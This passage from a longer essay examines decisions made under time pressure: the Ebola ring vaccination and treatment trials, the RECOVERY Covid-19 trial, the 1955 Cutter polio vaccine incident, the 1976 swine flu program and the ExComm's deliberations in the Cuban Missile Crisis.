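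By January, however, Liberia had fewer than ten new cases a week. At ten a week, a country of just over four million people would have about 520 cases in a year, and 28,000 people at average risk could expect three or four of them. In March the researchers postponed the large phase and expanded the small one to 1,500 people. According to CIDRAP's *Liberia trial finds Ebola vaccines yield year-long immune response*, 84 percent of those who got one vaccine and 71 percent of those who got the other had a strong antibody response a month after vaccination, compared with 3 percent of the placebo group. But nobody knew what antibody level protects a person, so these results could not replace a count of cases.

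A newly created ethics board and a young drug regulator each finished reviewing the Liberian trial in under two weeks, so formal review did not hold it up. The president approved the trial only in late January, after Liberia's vice president and the US ambassador had intervened.

STRIVE took longer to start. Staff from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention made their first field visit in October 2014. Sierra Leone's monthly cases peaked in November at about 2,000. The team chose a vaccine on 30 January and got clearance from the US drug regulator four weeks later, but it also had to install freezers that could hold −80°C, find reliable power for them, renovate clinics and train at least 350 people. It gave the first injection on 9 April. By August it had enrolled 8,673 health workers and other frontline staff, well above its original target. The trial produced useful safety data,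 but it could not estimate efficacy because doctors investigated 64 participants for suspected Ebola and confirmed no cases.

Researchers could have done some of this work years earlier. The vaccine that STRIVE used, rVSV-ZEBOV, is a livestock virus altered to carry a protein from the surface of the Ebola virus. It had protected monkeys by 2005, but the first human safety trials had not begun by late summer 2014, so they had to take place during the emergency. Researchers in Switzerland paused one in December when some volunteers developed arthritis, and resumed it in January at a lower dose. When STRIVE's leaders chose the vaccine, fewer than 100 people had received a dose at least as high as the one they planned to use. The PREVAIL researchers concluded that early safety trials should be complete before an outbreak, with larger trials ready to start as soon as one occurs.

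### How the ring trial worked

In Guinea, a group led by WHO began randomizing people on 1 April 2015, two months after PREVAIL opened. Its advantage was a design that took the trial to wherever the virus was spreading. Health workers had used a similar approach to eradicate smallpox, vaccinating the people around each new case. *The ring vaccination trial* (2015) sets out how the researchers turned it into an experiment:

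1. A laboratory confirms a case of Ebola. Within a day or two, a team visits the patient's community and asks permission to work there.
2. A second team lists the patient's contacts and the contacts of those contacts, such as neighbors and extended family. Everyone on the list belongs to the ring.
3. Once the list is closed, the team telephones for a random assignment. The ring will get the vaccine either immediately or after 21 days.
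4. Staff ask each eligible adult for consent, and only then reveal the assignment.
5. The national surveillance service, which does not know the assignments, looks for new cases. The researchers count those that begin at least ten days after randomization.

The second layer of contacts was essential because many of the patient's direct contacts might already have been infected before the team arrived. The researchers ignored cases from the first ten days for the same reason, and because a vaccine needs time to work. They chose a 21-day wait because about 95 percent of people who develop Ebola do so within that time.

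*Efficacy and effectiveness of an rVSV-vectored vaccine in preventing Ebola virus disease* (Henao-Restrepo, Camacho and colleagues, 2017) gives the final results. Over the whole epidemic, about 0.13 percent of people in the three countries caught Ebola. In the rings, 105 of 11,841 people (0.9 percent) did, even though many had received the vaccine. By the earlier formula, a trial in a group with a sevenfold higher rate can be one seventh the size.

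Using rings also requires more participants, because people in the same ring share the same exposure, so 50 of them provide less information than 50 unrelated people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample size needed for unrelated people by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of a ring and *ρ* measures how similar its members' risks are. The planners assumed rings of 50 and a *ρ* of 0.05, which gives a factor of 3.45. They wanted 190 rings, or 9,500 people, who would provide about as much information as 2,750 unrelated participants.

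### The result and the decision to stop

The researchers randomized 98 rings, about half the number they wanted.

| | Immediate vaccination | Delayed vaccination |
|---|---|---|
| Rings | 51 | 47 |
| People listed | 4,539 | 4,557 |
| People eligible | 3,232 | 3,096 |
| People vaccinated | 2,119 | 2,041, after 21 days |
| Cases among eligible people, days 0–9 | 20 | 21 |
| Cases from day 10, main comparison | 0, among those vaccinated | 16, among all those eligible |

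The vaccine's estimated efficacy was 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 68.9 to 100. The two groups had similar numbers of early cases, which suggests that they faced about the same risk before the vaccine could take effect.

The statistical test uses counts of rings instead of people. The 16 cases occurred in seven of the 47 delayed rings. If the vaccine did nothing and seven of the 98 rings were going to have such cases anyway, the chance that all seven would be delayed rings is (47/98) × (46/97) × … × (41/92), or 0.0045, which matches the published *p*-value.

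The trial's rules for stopping early required a p-value below 0.0027. An independent monitoring board reviewed the interim data in July 2015 and noted that they did not meet this threshold. It recommended ending delayed vaccination anyway, because no vaccinated person had fallen ill after the tenth day and there were too few new cases to form many more rings. The researchers stopped randomizing on 31 July and offered immediate vaccination to every later ring. The result was close to the threshold. With the final counts, a case in one more of the delayed rings would have lowered the p-value to 0.002.

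Slow preparation also reduced the evidence the trial could collect. Guinea had 476 cases between March 2015 and January 2016, and the researchers formed no ring around 281 of them. Most of those 281 came in March and April, when many teams were still in training.

### Disputes about the estimate

After the interim report, outside commentators suggested other analyses. The main analysis compared people who had accepted the vaccine with everyone eligible in the delayed rings, including people who refused it or were away. People who accept a vaccine may differ from those who don't, for instance by being more careful, so Henao-Restrepo and colleagues added a comparison with people in the delayed rings who had consented on the first day. That group had ten cases, and the lower end of the interval fell to 63.5 percent. A US advisory committee used this stricter comparison in its advice, *Use of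 Ebola Vaccine*.

Comparing everyone in the immediate rings with everyone in the delayed rings, vaccinated or not, avoids bias from who accepts the vaccine. This comparison gave a 64.6 percent reduction in cases. That figure should be lower than the vaccine's efficacy, because about a third of the eligible people in the immediate rings were not vaccinated, nor was anyone ineligible. It is also less certain. *Ring vaccination with rVSV-ZEBOV under expanded access* reports an interim estimate of 75.1 percent, with a confidence interval from −7.1 to 94.2, so the interim comparison alone could not rule out that the vaccination program had no effect.

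Stopping early also tends to exaggerate an effect, since researchers are more likely to stop when chance has favored the treatment. However, no cases appeared after the tenth day among 1,677 people vaccinated in 19 rings outside the randomized comparison. The immediate rings also contained more high-risk contacts, which would have made the vaccine look worse. The trial is good evidence that the vaccine protects people, but much weaker evidence that it is 100 percent effective. The data would also fit a vaccine that fails almost a third of the time.

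### ZMapp and the argument over randomizing

Researchers testing treatments also ran out of patients. ZMapp, a mixture of three antibodies, had worked well in monkeys. Its trial began in March 2015 with a target of 200 patients and had enrolled 72 when the outbreak ended in January 2016, according to NEJM Journal Watch. *A randomized, controlled trial of ZMapp for ebola virus infection* (2016) reports that 8 of 36 patients (22 percent) died with ZMapp and standard care, compared with 13 of 35 (37 percent) with standard care alone. The researchers put the probability that ZMapp helped at 91.2 percent, below the 97.5 percent threshold they had set in advance.

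The death rate was 15 percentage points lower with ZMapp, with an interval running from 36 points lower to 7 points higher. If the trial had enrolled 200 patients and the death rates had been the same, the interval would have run from about 2 to 27 points lower. The missing 128 patients may therefore have been enough to show that ZMapp worked.

Some people objected to randomizing anyone during such an epidemic because a trial leaves some people without a product that might save their lives. In Liberia, officials, lawmakers, academics and human rights activists raised the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. They also wanted a guarantee that Liberians would get any vaccine that worked. In Guinea, national and international concern about leaving people unprotected ruled out a placebo. STRIVE's planners rejected a placebo partly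 because people who got it might think they were protected and take more risks.

The case for randomizing was that nobody knew whether the products worked, and giving them to everyone might never show whether they did. Apart from the ZMapp trial, the epidemic produced eight treatment studies, none of them randomized, according to *Anti-Ebola therapy for patients with Ebola virus disease*. In one, doctors gave the antiviral drug favipiravir to every patient and compared their results with those of earlier patients. *Discovering Drugs for the Treatment of Ebola Virus* calls the evidence on that drug inconclusive.

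Guinea's 21-day wait was a reasonable compromise. Eligible people in every ring could get the vaccine within three weeks, and the researchers still had a comparison group. But some of the 16 people who fell ill in the delayed rings would probably have stayed well if they had been vaccinated immediately.

### Two trials that started in time

The next large test of Ebola treatments began while the disease was still spreading. An outbreak started in the Democratic Republic of Congo in August 2018, and doctors there first gave four experimental drugs under an emergency protocol with no control group, as *Insights on Current FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies Against Ebola Virus Infection* describes. On 20 November Congolese and international researchers began randomizing patients among three of these drugs, in a trial called PALM, and in January 2019 they added the fourth, REGN-EB3. By 9 August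 2019 they had enrolled 681 of a planned 725, Mulangu, Dodd and colleagues report in *A randomized, controlled trial of Ebola Virus Disease therapeutics*. That day they stopped using two of the drugs, because interim results from 499 patients showed that the other two were better. NIH's *Investigational Drugs Reduce Risk of Death from Ebola Virus Disease* (2019) gives the final death rates:

| Drug | Deaths within 28 days | Death rate |
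|---|---|---|
| REGN-EB3 | 52 of 155 | 34% |
| mAb114 | 61 of 174 | 35% |
| ZMapp | 84 of 169 | 50% |
| Remdesivir | 93 of 175 | 53% |

Violent attacks forced staff and patients to evacuate treatment centers during the PALM trial. The researchers were lucky that the outbreak lasted long enough for them to enroll the patients they needed. Every patient received one of the four drugs, so the trial did not settle whether ZMapp was better than standard care alone.

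Britain's RECOVERY trial tested treatments for patients hospitalized with Covid-19. Its organizers enrolled their first patient on 19 March 2020, nine days after submitting the protocol, according to *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality*. They kept the procedures simple enough for busy hospitals and compared several drugs with usual care at the same time. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* reports that they had randomized 11,303 patients at 176 hospitals by 8 June.

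On 16 June 2020, 89 days after the first patient joined, the RECOVERY trial team announced that dexamethasone, a common steroid, reduced the death rate by about a third among patients on mechanical ventilators. *Efficacy and safety profile of corticosteroids and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs in COVID-19* reports a reduction of 2.8 percentage points across all patients, or about one death prevented for every 36 people treated. A trial the size of ZMapp's could not have detected a difference that small. *Hydroxychloroquine and dexamethasone in COVID-19* notes that the same team had announced eleven days earlier that hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug that many doctors were using, did not work.

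RECOVERY had an easier start than the Ebola trials, because Covid-19 was far more common and hospitals already stocked dexamethasone and knew its side effects. But it still had to start quickly. STRIVE's team needed 167 days to get from its first field visit to its first injection. If RECOVERY had taken that long to start after its protocol was submitted, it would have begun in late August, when British hospitals had few Covid-19 patients, and would have had to wait for the next wave. Trials like these need a protocol, approvals and a product ready while there are still enough patients to provide an answer.

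## Safety checks cut short: polio vaccine in 1955 and swine flu in 1976

American officials had a clear trial result for the polio vaccine by 12 April 1955, and companies began shipping it almost at once. Within two weeks some of the vaccinated children were paralyzed, because several batches contained live virus. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu pandemic that never came. The two programs went wrong in different ways, though people often cite them together as warnings against haste.

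### The trial, the warnings and the license

Polio can destroy the nerves that control the muscles, and in the 1950s it struck mainly children during summer epidemics. Jonas Salk, at the University of Pittsburgh, grew the virus in monkey kidney cells and killed it with formaldehyde so that it could train the immune system without causing the disease. According to AAI's *Polio Vaccine* (2026), Salk used killed virus partly because it would take less time to test. A charity, the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, organized the field trial in 1954. Well over a million children took part, and some received salt water instead of vaccine (Meier, *The Biggest Public Health Experiment Ever*).

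The Foundation's advisers postponed the trial for four weeks because early lots of vaccine failed safety tests. According to the program calendar in the Public Health Service's *Technical Report on Poliomyelitis Vaccine* (1955), two of the first six lots that the government's laboratory tested in March 1954 contained live virus, and two more failed the manufacturers' own tests. The trial went ahead after ten new batches passed and about 7,500 children in the Pittsburgh area received commercially made vaccine without harm. The manufacturer's laboratory, Salk's and the government's each checked every lot used in the trial.

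The checks on the vaccine for general use were weaker. In August 1954, before anyone knew the trial's result, the Foundation had ordered up to 27 million milliliters to keep the companies in production. From January 1955 the companies sent the government samples and records of each lot they hoped to sell. On 12 April Thomas Francis, who had analyzed the trial, announced that the vaccine worked. Consultants met the same day and unanimously recommended approval, and the government licensed six manufacturers.

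Officials could act that quickly because they already had the records for 40 lots. But government scientists had finished cell-culture tests for live virus on only about half the lots they released, and monkey tests on only six. They approved most lots on the manufacturers' paperwork. The review suffered from survivorship bias because that paperwork covered only the lots a company wanted to sell, and officials learned nothing about the ones it had thrown away.

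According to later accounts, Bernice Eddy, a scientist in the government laboratory, saw monkeys fall ill after injections of vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a California company, and warned her superiors. The official calendar does not mention any such warning and lists six lots as fully tested by 12 April, with no live virus found. But it includes the failures of March 1954, so the government knew that experienced companies could follow the instructions and still produce live virus.

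### Why some virus survived the formaldehyde

Salk relied mainly on the killing process to make the vaccine safe, and treated the final tests as a backup. *Some Statistical Aspects of Safety Testing the Salk Poliomyelitis Vaccine*, a 1956 paper by the government statisticians Cornfield, Halperin and Moore, describes his reasoning. To measure how much virus was left, a laboratory diluted the liquid until half a milliliter infected only half the cell cultures. A fresh batch could need a millionfold dilution to reach that point. In the paper's example, each day in formaldehyde reduces the dilution needed by a factor of about 250, so after two and a half days half a milliliter of undiluted liquid infects only half the cultures.

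Ordinary measurements stopped there. The readings up to that point fell along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step down is a tenfold reduction. Salk extended the line beyond the measurements and wrote that treating the virus for three times as long as it took to reach that point gave a margin "which guarantees absolute safety".

The line stays straight only if formaldehyde reaches every virus particle equally well. Cornfield and his colleagues calculated what would happen if bits of tissue shielded a tiny fraction of the particles. (They give the fraction as one in a million, but their figures imply one in a hundred million.) The table shows how much liquid would contain one infectious dose.

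| Days in formaldehyde | No virus shielded | One particle in 100 million shielded |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 ml | 0.5 ml |
| 4 | 2,000 ml | 49 ml |
| 6 | 125 million ml | 50 ml |

The two cases were indistinguishable up to day 2.5, when the measurements stopped, but by day 6 they differed by a factor of 2.5 million. More time in formaldehyde would not have helped in the second case. Something like this seems to have happened at one manufacturer. In its records, 12 of 104 batches contained live virus after the treatment should have killed all of it, and their early measurements looked no different from those of batches that passed.

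Offit, a physician who wrote a book on the incident, blames poor filtration, which left cell debris in the liquid. Gavi's review of the book, *The Cutter Incident by Paul Offit*, adds that manufacturers had a 55-page protocol for the trial vaccine but only five pages for the commercial one, which left room for different methods. Offit found that all five companies in the rollout had trouble reproducing Salk's straight line. The companies therefore had evidence against Salk's assumption in their failed batches, but the government had not asked for it.

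### What a small sample can miss

A laboratory cannot test a whole batch, because testing uses up the vaccine. If a batch contains *m* live virus particles per milliliter, spread at random, and the laboratory tests *v* milliliters, the chance that the test finds none is e^(−*mv*), assuming it detects any particle in the sample.

Suppose a batch of vaccine contains one live virus particle in every 500 ml, and the laboratory tests 60 ml. The sample would contain an average of 60/500, or 0.12, particles, so the batch would pass with probability e^(−0.12), or about 89 percent. But about 200 of every 100,000 one-milliliter doses filled from it would contain live virus.

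| Volume tested | Chance that this batch passes |
|---|---|
| 60 ml | 89% |
| 500 ml | 37% |
| 1,000 ml | 14% |
| 2,500 ml | 0.7% |

Far fewer than 200 children would be paralyzed, since most people who catch polio never develop paralysis. Cornfield and his colleagues cite a study that estimated one paralytic case for every 710 infections by mouth, but nobody knew the figure for injected virus.

The discarded batches would also have been informative. If a company makes ten batches like this one and tests 60 ml of each, there is a 70 percent chance (1 − e^(−1.2)) that at least one fails. An official who learned of the failure would have good reason to distrust the other batches, which are just as contaminated. But under the rules of April 1955, the company could discard the failed batch and submit the rest.

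Cornfield and colleagues turned this into a rule that would approve a vaccine lot only as part of a run of consecutive passes. With 4,500 ml tested each time, 20 passes in a row would give about 99 percent confidence that no more than 5 doses in 100,000 contained live virus, though no amount of testing could bring that limit to zero.

### The recall and the casualties

On 25 April the Public Health Service heard that a child in Chicago had become paralyzed about a week after an injection of Cutter vaccine. Five more reports came from California the next day. Some of the children lived in areas with no other polio cases, and paralysis tended to begin in the injected limb. On 27 April the Surgeon General, Leonard Scheele, asked Cutter to recall its vaccine, and the company notified its distributors in less than an hour.

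The recall, based on six cases, could hardly have come much faster, but most of the damage was already done. *A Summary of Data On Cases of Poliomyelitis* (Nathanson and Hall, 1955) traces 170 of 204 cases to injections given by 23 April, two days before the first report. Paralysis typically began about nine days after the injection, and by then thousands of other children had received the same vaccine.

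Scheele's advisers at first supported continuing with the other companies' vaccine. On 5 and 6 May a smaller group heard the manufacturers describe their full experience, including the lots that had failed. Scheele suspended the national program on 7 May, after more than five million people had received an injection.

The most detailed early count, in Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall's *Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955*, linked 204 cases to Cutter's vaccine. Of these, 158 were paralytic, and 11 people died. Only 79 of the patients had received the vaccine, while 105 were relatives of vaccinated people and 20 were other contacts. Later totals vary. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) attributes more than 250 cases to the vaccine. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* gives 164 cases of severe paralysis and 10 deaths, while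 Offit gives 200 cases of severe paralysis, 10 deaths and 70,000 mild illnesses. The 70,000 must be an estimate, because investigators in 1955 counted only diagnosed polio.

About 400,000 people received Cutter's vaccine, and there were roughly 40 paralytic cases per 100,000 recipients, including cases among their contacts. In the field trial areas, about 50 per 100,000 children aged five to nine developed paralytic polio in 1954, and the vaccine tested in the trial prevented at least half of such cases. On those figures, Cutter's vaccine caused more paralysis that spring than a good vaccine might have prevented in a year.

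The contamination varied by lot. Two lots used in Idaho accounted for 67 of the 204 cases, while other Cutter lots caused no known cases. One lot from another company, Wyeth, also came under suspicion, but repeated tests found no live virus in it.

### How vaccination resumed

Better testing would probably have caught the problem. After the recall, laboratories tested 16 of Cutter's 17 lots in cell cultures and many of them in monkeys. All six lots that had produced an unusual number of polio cases tested positive, as did two others. The cell-culture tests used less than six liters of vaccine in all, under 400 ml per lot.

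Government scientists visited the factories one by one. On 13 May they cleared some of Parke Davis's vaccine again. Two weeks later all six companies accepted stricter rules, which added tests at two points in production. Time (1955) reported that companies had previously tested only small samples. By 1956 a manufacturer had to test 1,000 ml of each single-strain batch and another 1,500 ml after combining the three strains. A new technical committee also considered how consistently each factory had produced safe lots.

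Companies released 37.5 million ml of vaccine under the new rules by the end of 1955, and nobody linked any of it to further cases. The vaccine also worked. In New York State outside New York City, the rate of paralytic polio that season was 4 per 100,000 among vaccinated children and 21 per 100,000 among unvaccinated children. This comparison is weaker evidence than a randomized trial because parents chose whether to vaccinate, but its result agrees with the trial's.

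Skipping the checks did not save time in the end. The government released about 10.5 million ml of vaccine in the first 15 days, but only 1.8 million between the new rules in late May and 8 July. If it had paused for another four weeks, as in 1954, to test larger samples and ask about failed lots, it might well have delivered more vaccine by the summer.

### Fort Dix and the March decision

Early in 1976, soldiers at Fort Dix, an Army base in New Jersey, caught a flu virus that scientists associated with pigs. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) explains that it was the same broad type, H1N1, as the 1918 pandemic virus. That pandemic caused about 546,000 excess deaths in the United States, according to *Pandemic Influenza Planning, United States, 1978–2008*. H1N1 had stopped circulating among people in 1957, so younger people had little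 or no immunity.

The outbreak was small. Blood tests showed that the virus had infected about 200 men, one or two of whom died. A former director of the national infectious disease institute recalls in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the illness was otherwise mild. One man who died had left his sickbed to join a forced march.

Officials had to decide quickly because vaccine takes months to make. They could make enough for everyone and start giving it in the autumn, or make it and hold it until the virus appeared somewhere else. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), a report commissioned by the next health secretary, found that one member of the advisory committee, Russell Alexander, had raised the second option, but so mildly that other members remembered only something vague about stockpiling. He later told Neustadt and Fineberg that "you should be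 conservative about putting foreign material into the human body". On 24 March President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate nearly the whole population.

### Liability, vaccination and the halt

The manufacturers' insurers refused to cover the swine flu program. If 200 million people were vaccinated, many would fall ill soon afterwards by coincidence, and some would sue. In 1958, a California jury had decided that Cutter was not negligent but still had to pay for the injuries its polio vaccine caused. *The Cutter Incident* (Treanor, 2006) describes the case as a landmark in product liability. The dispute lasted until August 1976, when Congress passed a law requiring people to bring claims against the federal government instead of the companies.

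Vaccination began on 1 October, 191 days after Ford's announcement, even though nobody had found the virus spreading outside Fort Dix. The program reached more than 40 million people in eleven weeks.

Late in the year, doctors reported cases among vaccinated people of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, often causing paralysis and sometimes death. Some cases occur every year without vaccination, so epidemiologists had to work out whether there were more than usual, and whether doctors were just looking harder for them. Most concluded that the excess was real. The government suspended the program on 16 December. *Vaccine Hesitancy* puts the excess at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which would be roughly 400 to 450 cases.

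No practical trial would have revealed a risk of one extra case per 100,000 people. Edwin Kilbourne, the virologist whose laboratory prepared the vaccine strain, mentions a clinical trial in 3,000 people in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*. The chance of even one extra case appearing in a trial of that size is about 3 percent. In the large Covid-19 trials of 2020, which kept their two months of follow-up, about 15,000 people received Moderna's vaccine and about 22,000 received Pfizer's. At the same rate, the chances of a case appearing would have been about 14 and 20 percent. A single case would not have shown that the vaccine was the cause, since it might have been a coincidence.

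### Whether officials should have waited

Neustadt and Fineberg mainly criticize officials for deciding in March both to manufacture the vaccine and to use it. The manufacturing decision could not wait, but officials could have put off the decision to use the vaccine until autumn. The program also had no stop rule, a condition set in advance under which officials would halt or reconsider it. For example, they could have agreed to store the vaccine if nobody had found another outbreak by 1 October. Without such a rule, the lack of new cases did not force anyone to reconsider. At Macondo, by contrast, BP and the government agreed before the pressure test which readings would make them reopen the well.

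Congress's auditors reached a similar conclusion. Their one major recommendation was that officials who have to act on very little scientific evidence should set points for formally reviewing the program, according to *Reflections*, the final chapter of Neustadt and Fineberg's report.

Stopping without a plan also caused problems. The government withheld flu vaccine after the Guillain-Barré reports, and Joseph Califano, who took over as health secretary in January 1977, had to decide within two weeks whether to release it.

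Thirty years later, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination. He had publicly predicted a possible pandemic in February 1976 and, as he acknowledges, had advised the government. The practical argument for his position is that stockpiled vaccine protects nobody until it is injected. The program took eleven weeks to vaccinate about a fifth of the population, and a fast-moving flu might have spread across the country in that time. *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program*, by two of the officials who ran it, argues that if the virus had spread, the benefit of vaccination would have far outweighed the risk of Guillain-Barré.

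A rough calculation partly supports them. The 1918 pandemic killed about 530 of every 100,000 Americans. Suppose an equally deadly pandemic had come in 1976, and that waiting for the first new outbreak before vaccinating would have caused a tenth as many deaths, or 53 per 100,000. Vaccinating early caused about one case of Guillain-Barré per 100,000. Even if each case counts as heavily as a death, early vaccination is the better choice when the chance of such a pandemic is above 1/53, or about 2 percent. In March, with a new virus passing between soldiers, an estimate above 2 percent was reasonable. It was much harder to justify in October, after more than seven months without another outbreak. The defense is therefore stronger for the decision to make the vaccine than for the decision to start using it.

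The remedy for either program would have done little for the other. In 1955 the need was real, since polio returned every summer, and storing the vaccine until an outbreak would have left children unprotected. Officials had skipped a check that could have found the live virus and would have taken a few weeks. In 1976, more testing would not have revealed the danger, and officials' mistake was keeping to a deadline after the reason for it had weakened. A program can safely cut checks only if the people running it know which failures the remaining checks would catch. Hurrying is safe only if someone has to confirm, on a date set in advance, that the emergency is still real.

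## Decisions in days: the Cuban Missile Crisis

On the morning of 16 October 1962, President Kennedy told his advisers that the United States would certainly destroy the Soviet missile sites that a U-2 spy plane had photographed in Cuba. By midnight on 18 October, less than three days later, he and most of the advisers preferred a naval blockade. Officials in the swine flu program, by contrast, kept to their first decision for nearly nine months. On 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles, and the United States had not attacked Cuba.

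The group consisted of about a dozen senior officials and others whose advice Kennedy wanted. It became known as the ExComm, short for Executive Committee of the National Security Council, a title Kennedy made official on 22 October. He secretly recorded many of its meetings, so historians can compare what participants said with what they later remembered. Parts of the tapes are hard to hear, and the John F. Kennedy Library's *Cuban Missile Crisis Meetings* (1962) warns that every transcript is imperfect.

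### From an air strike to a blockade

At the first meeting, which the John F. Kennedy Library has transcribed, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara insisted that any air strike come before the missiles were ready, because Soviet crews might fire the ones that survived. He thought the strike should also hit airfields, and that it might kill two or three thousand Cubans. Secretary of State Dean Rusk suggested warning Khrushchev and America's allies first, but Kennedy worried that a warning would give the Soviets time to prepare. Kennedy listed several options and said, "We're certainly going to do number one," which was a strike on the missile sites alone.

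A blockade came up that morning only as an addition to bombing. General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the armed services), wanted a blockade to keep out replacement missiles after planes had destroyed the first ones. In the evening, according to the John F. Kennedy Library's *Off the Record Meeting on Cuba*, McNamara proposed it as a separate course between diplomacy and attack. By then the air strike looked much larger. The Chiefs opposed hitting only the missiles, and their rough plan called for 700 to 1,000 flights a day for five days. An invasion might follow, with 90,000 to more than 150,000 troops. McNamara thought any such attack would almost certainly bring a Soviet military response somewhere in the world.

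Kennedy did not have to choose that night. McNamara told him that the forces could start preparing and that he could order a strike as late as 24 hours beforehand. The advisers could keep talking until outsiders found out, which McNamara thought would take about a week and Kennedy thought would take two or three days. To keep the secret, Kennedy stuck to his public schedule, campaigning in Connecticut on 17 October and chairing a budget meeting the next morning.

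Few people wanted to do nothing, although McNamara believed the missiles did not change the military balance at all. Kennedy had said publicly in September that he would not accept such weapons in Cuba. Most of his advisers feared that if he backed down, the Soviets would move against West Berlin, which the Western powers held inside communist East Germany.

*The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali and Zelikow 2001) includes the discussion of 18 October in which McNamara said he leaned toward a blockade. His main objection to bombing was that it would kill several hundred Russians. Attorney General Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, pressed him on the plan's weakest point, that the Soviets could keep building the missiles already in Cuba. McNamara agreed that they would. Around midnight the president dictated a note that opinion had "obviously switched" to a blockade, which would at first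 stop only weapons shipments and could be tightened later.

The Joint Chiefs still wanted a surprise attack when Kennedy met them the next morning. Kennedy opened by warning that the Soviets might answer an attack on Cuba by taking Berlin, leaving him no response except nuclear weapons. Curtis LeMay, who commanded the Air Force, disagreed about Berlin and called the blockade "almost as bad as the appeasement at Munich." Sheldon Stern, a former historian at the Kennedy Library, writes for the History News Network that the president had come to reveal a decision, not to consult. The transcript is less clear, since Kennedy asked how soon a strike could be ready, and McNamara then told the Chiefs to prepare for two alternative courses.

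Kennedy approved the blockade on 20 October, announced it on television on 22 October and put it into effect two days later. He called it a quarantine because a blockade is an act of war under international law. He could tighten, relax or call off the quarantine, whereas an attack that killed Russians would have been irreversible. But waiting also carried a risk, because work on the sites continued and, by McNamara's reasoning, a strike became more dangerous as more missiles became ready to fire.

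### The memoir and the tapes

Robert Kennedy (1969), in *Thirteen Days*, a memoir published after his death, called the time for private debate essential. If the group had been forced to decide within twenty-four hours, he wrote, its course would have been "quite different and filled with far greater risks." (Thirteen days compressed tenfold, as in one later thought experiment, would be about 31 hours.)

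The tapes support him on this point. On the first morning the president expected to bomb the sites, and McNamara said the forces could do it within hours if they had to. Taylor and LeMay argued that the Soviets would respond to any warning by hiding the missiles in the woods, which was another reason for a quick surprise attack. According to Naftali and Zelikow, the missiles were far too large to move into dense woods, but American officials took several more days to realize it.

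The political scientist Graham Allison makes a similar argument about the first 48 hours in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis*. He quotes a note in which Robert Kennedy wrote, "if we go in, we go in hard." But Stern dates the note to the night of 27 October, so it is poor evidence of what the group would have done at the start.

On other matters the memoir is much less reliable. Theodore Sorensen, the president's speechwriter, helped put it together, as *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) points out. Stern lists its conflicts with the tapes in the History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis ExComm Meetings*, including these:

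| Claim in *Thirteen Days* | Stern's account of the evidence |
|---|---|
| Robert Kennedy supported the blockade | He went on pressing for an invasion after 18 October, and later suggested bombing the missiles instead of confronting ships |
| McNamara was the blockade's strongest advocate by 17 October | McNamara continued to call for a full invasion |
| The president had ordered the removal of American missiles from Turkey before the crisis | He had discussed removing them but had never given the order |
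| Robert Kennedy and others persuaded the group to ignore Khrushchev's demand for a missile trade | The president rejected almost unanimous advice to refuse the trade, and accepted it secretly |

Stern overstates parts of his case. McNamara did lean toward a blockade on 18 October, only a day later than the memoir claims. Robert Lovett, a former defense secretary who had kept notes, recalled that Robert Kennedy agreed with him that evening about starting with a less violent step. Stern accepts that Robert Kennedy backed the blockade, but only "briefly and reluctantly". Most likely, Robert Kennedy wavered, as McNamara did, and the memoir left this out.

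### The private offer on Turkey

On 26 October Khrushchev privately offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade Cuba. The next day he publicly demanded that the United States also remove its Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey. Both sides were already familiar with the idea. McNamara had said on 18 October that the United States would probably have to give up at least its missiles in Turkey and Italy to get the missiles out of Cuba. An American intelligence estimate from about 25 October, in a State Department collection, suggested that Moscow was waiting to see whether a trade of bases would gain support.

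Even so, most of the ExComm, including McNamara, opposed the trade. The *October 27, 1962 ExComm Transcripts* show that the president thought it would look fair and reasonable to other people. In his public reply that evening, he promised only not to invade. He also sent his brother to see the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin.

In the memoir, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no formal exchange, but that the missiles in Turkey will be gone soon after the crisis. He asks for an answer by the next day and warns that otherwise the United States will remove the Soviet missiles itself. The National Security Archive labels this version "edited" and presents it alongside Dobrynin's cable. In 1989, Sorensen admitted cutting language from Robert Kennedy's diary that made the missiles in Turkey an explicit part of the deal.

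In Time's *The Lessons of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, officials who had known about the assurance confirmed that Robert Kennedy gave it on the president's instructions, but still insisted that it was not a "deal". Khrushchev accepted the terms on the morning of 28 October, and the American public heard only about the promise not to invade.

### What thirteen days were too short for

The ExComm never found out how many nuclear weapons were in Cuba. Analysts could identify the missile sites quickly because they had photographs of similar sites in the Soviet Union and technical data from a spy, Oleg Penkovsky. They had no comparable way to find warheads, and on 16 October the CIA had no evidence of any near the launchers. The New York Review of Books reports that the first warheads had arrived on 4 October, and that by 28 October Cuba held all the warheads for the medium- and intermediate-range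 missiles. The blockade kept out the intermediate-range missiles but came too late to keep out their warheads.

The president also did not know about roughly 100 tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons in Cuba. Moscow had forbidden the Soviet commander to use them without its permission, though nobody can know whether his troops would have obeyed under attack. Allison is therefore too confident in thinking that the commander would almost certainly have used them against an invasion. Former American officials learned about these weapons at a conference in 1992, thirty years after they had discussed invading. American intelligence had also estimated that there were about 10,000 Soviet troops on the island, but there were about 43,000.

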